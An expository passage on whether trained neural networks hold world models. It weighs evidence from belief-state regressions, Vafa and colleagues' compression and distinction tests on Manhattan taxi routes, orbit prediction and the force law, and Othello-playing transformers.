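The regression failed on each layer of the RRXOR network separately, and succeeded only when Shai and colleagues joined the activations of all the layers into one long vector. Their explanation is that the network can discard distinctions before the final layer if they no longer matter for the next symbol. This is plausible, but the last layer of a transformer does not receive the earlier layers' activations as separate vectors, so the regression may have assembled a posterior that no single part of the network has. The longer vector also gives the regression more freedom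 in fitting the 36 points. One could test whether this freedom explains the success by shuffling the 36 posteriors among the groups of sequences that share a posterior, then fitting the regression again. If it succeeded equally well, the activations would distinguish the posteriors but the geometry would come from the regression.

Shai and colleagues did not test whether changing the activations would change the predictions accordingly, and they say they have not shown how, or whether, the network updates its posterior by Bayes' theorem. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a trained network encodes a posterior than that it uses one. They also note that Rick Goldstein hand-picked weights with which a transformer solves the RRXOR task perfectly without encoding the posteriors linearly. The task therefore does not require a linear encoding, though training tends to produce one.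 They report that Keenan Pepper found the same geometry in recurrent networks.

The processes in these experiments have three to five states and two or three symbols. In a board game, the theory treats each possible board as a separate state, so a full posterior would need far more numbers than an activation contains. If a network stores a posterior over boards, it must use a compressed form, perhaps one signal per square, as Othello-GPT appears to do. Language would require even more compression, and nobody can calculate the correct posterior for an ordinary text to compare with the activations.

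### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A network can predict legal moves well without tracking a hidden state if most moves are legal. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, imagine a game in which players drop discs into a board with seven columns, each 1,000 squares high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, but its move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because a column is rarely full.

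They therefore proposed two tests of the network's predictions further ahead in the sequence. In both, the network "accepts" a continuation if it gives every symbol in it a probability above 1 per cent. The compression test takes two sequences that lead to the same state and checks whether the network accepts the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two sequences that lead to different states. For continuations that should be possible after only one of them, it checks whether the network accepts them after that one and rejects them after the other. These are versions of invariance and sensitivity that can be tested without access to the activations.

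Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to taxi directions in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives a starting point, a destination and a list of compass directions such as "north" and "east". The list doesn't give the current intersection, so a network can find it only by combining the starting point with all the directions so far. The team trained networks on three kinds of route: shortest paths, shortest paths with random changes to the length of each street to imitate traffic, and random walks.

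| Training routes | Legal next turn (%) | Probe for current intersection (%) | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100 | 91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Paths with traffic | 100 | 92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100 | 99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct distinctions that the network makes. The 100s are rounded. The first network also produced the true shortest path for 97 per cent of new pairs of starting point and destination.

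The low recall of the networks trained on shortest paths is only weak evidence against them. A good navigator never suggests a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it would reject many continuations that the test counts as correct. The compression scores are stronger evidence, because two drivers at the same intersection with the same destination need the same directions, however they got there. The test used randomly generated routes, which a network trained on shortest paths would hardly ever have seen. That might explain the compression scores of those networks, but it doesn't explain the score of the network trained on random walks.

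The compression test is strict because a single disagreement among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. If disagreements were independent, a network that handled 97.7 per cent of continuations correctly would fail the test about half the time. But Vafa and colleagues found that the number of samples made little difference to the scores, so the errors are probably concentrated at certain intersections. In the network trained on shortest paths, errors were more common where more two-way streets met.

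Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by each network's routes. They used real streets wherever possible and added a new one only when a route could not be followed without it. Even the map for the network trained on random walks contained many impossible streets, such as one labelled north-west that ran east. For comparison, they added random errors to correct routes at the same rate as the network's errors. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to Manhattan, which suggests that the network's errors were not merely occasional slips by a system with a correct map.

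Vafa and colleagues tested the effect of detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen turn with another legal one, picked at random, and letting the network continue. With no detours, the network trained on shortest paths produced a valid route 99 per cent of the time. This fell to 69 per cent when they replaced 1 per cent of turns, and to 8 per cent when they replaced 10 per cent. The network trained on random walks still succeeded 97 per cent of the time when they replaced half the turns. Its training had included many roundabout routes, so detours were less unusual for it.

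The probe in the table could have detected a network that had lost track of its position, but not this problem. A network may have a signal for the current intersection and still respond differently depending on the route that led there, because its activations also contain other information about the route. The compression test cannot show whether the fault is in the position signal or in how later layers choose a turn. Editing that signal, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board, would help to separate the two.

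The same study tested language networks on puzzles about how three people are sitting in three seats. When the clues determined the arrangement completely, GPT-4 solved every puzzle. But when researchers gave a network two different sets of clues that left the same arrangements possible, it often gave different answers about whether a further clue could be true. GPT-4 passed this compression test 21 per cent of the time, and the best of the eight networks passed 53 per cent of the time. All eight date from 2024 or earlier, and the test depends on how a network answers written questions, so the results are better evidence of the test's value than of what current networks can do.

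### Orbits and the law of force

A network might pass all these tests on its original task without having a model that is useful for anything else. Kepler could predict where the planets would be, but Newton's laws also explained the forces on them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict where planets will be also learns to account for the forces on them.

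They simulated 10 million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variance on new systems. They then trained it further on small sets of examples in which the correct output was a simple function of the hidden state (the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities). If the network had a model of that state, it should have learned to give similar outputs for similar states. Across 100 such sets, it often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones.

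A more concrete test used the force on each planet, which according to Newton is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. After training on 1 per cent of the true forces in our own solar system, the network predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues also trained it to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 other systems, and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to describe its answers. For five different samples of systems the search found five different formulas, one of which was cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)). Three of the five did not contain the distance at all. When they gave another learner the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search found Newton's law.

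That comparison is partly unfair, because the orbits do not reveal everything in the formula. If a heavy planet and a light one start from the same place at the same velocity, they follow almost the same path around a sun, although the force on the heavy one is greater. A perfect predictor of orbits would therefore not need to track the planet's mass, and might have no way to estimate it. The theory behind Shai and colleagues' experiments suggests the same, since it requires a network to distinguish histories only when they have different futures. The other learner did better partly because it was given the masses.

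This does not explain the whole failure. A planet's mass stays the same throughout its orbit, so the force should still vary with 1/r². The examples from our solar system should also have allowed the network to learn a separate constant for each planet. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But a search for formulas returns its best fit even when there is no law to find, so we would also expect five strange formulas if the network's answers followed no simple rule.

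The study deliberately used further training because that is how people usually adapt large networks to new tasks. It therefore measures which functions a network learns readily, which the authors call its inductive bias. Even if a network does poorly, its activations may still contain the position and velocity. A probe might find them, and the network could hardly predict orbits so precisely without something equivalent.

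### Othello under the newer tests

Both studies by Vafa and colleagues included Othello, so several tests can be compared on the same game. In the 2024 study, they used Li and colleagues' networks. The one trained on random legal games scored 0.98 for compression, 0.99 for distinction precision and 1.00 for recall. It also still played legal games at least 96 per cent of the time, however many of its moves were replaced with others. This shows that a network can pass the tests that the taxi networks failed, and that a collection of local rules can be coherent enough to do so.

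The network trained on championship games scored 0.00 for compression. When Vafa and colleagues replaced one move in ten at random, it completed only 5 per cent of its games legally, although Li and colleagues' probe had read more than 90 per cent of the squares correctly. Experts avoid many legal moves, so the network's recall of 0.27 may partly reflect good play. That would not explain the compression score, because the same board should lead to the same moves whatever the order of the earlier ones. The network also had far fewer games to learn from.

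The 2025 study gave a less favourable result even for networks trained on random legal games. Vafa and colleagues assigned a 0 or a 1 to each board at random, trained each network further on a small number of examples, and checked whether it gave the same output for different transcripts that led to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer that had first learned to play Othello scored 0.70, and a transformer without this training scored 0.71. The first transformer scored 0.62 for giving different outputs to different boards, and the second scored 0.84. Other types of network gained more on the first measure from learning the game, but most of them also did worse on the second.

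Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks group together boards that have the same legal moves. When they trained networks to reproduce the board itself, the predicted board was often wrong in a few squares but still had exactly the right set of legal moves. Across all the networks they tested, outputs were more alike for two different boards if the same moves were legal on both.

This seems to conflict with the 99.6 per cent accuracy of a linear probe that reads the board. But the probe had millions of games available for training and had to find only a fixed direction for each square, whereas further training on a few examples changes the whole network and may build on whatever signals reduce the error fastest. One likely signal is the set of legal moves, which the network already has to produce. A signal for D5 could therefore exist and determine the legal moves without much influencing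 what the network learns next.

Researchers could check this by editing the network's internal representation of the board after the further training. If flipping D5 changed the network's answer to a question that depended on D5, the network would be using its model of the board for the new task, even if badly. If flipping D5 changed the legal moves the network predicted but not its answer, the network would have a model of the board but not be using it for the new task.
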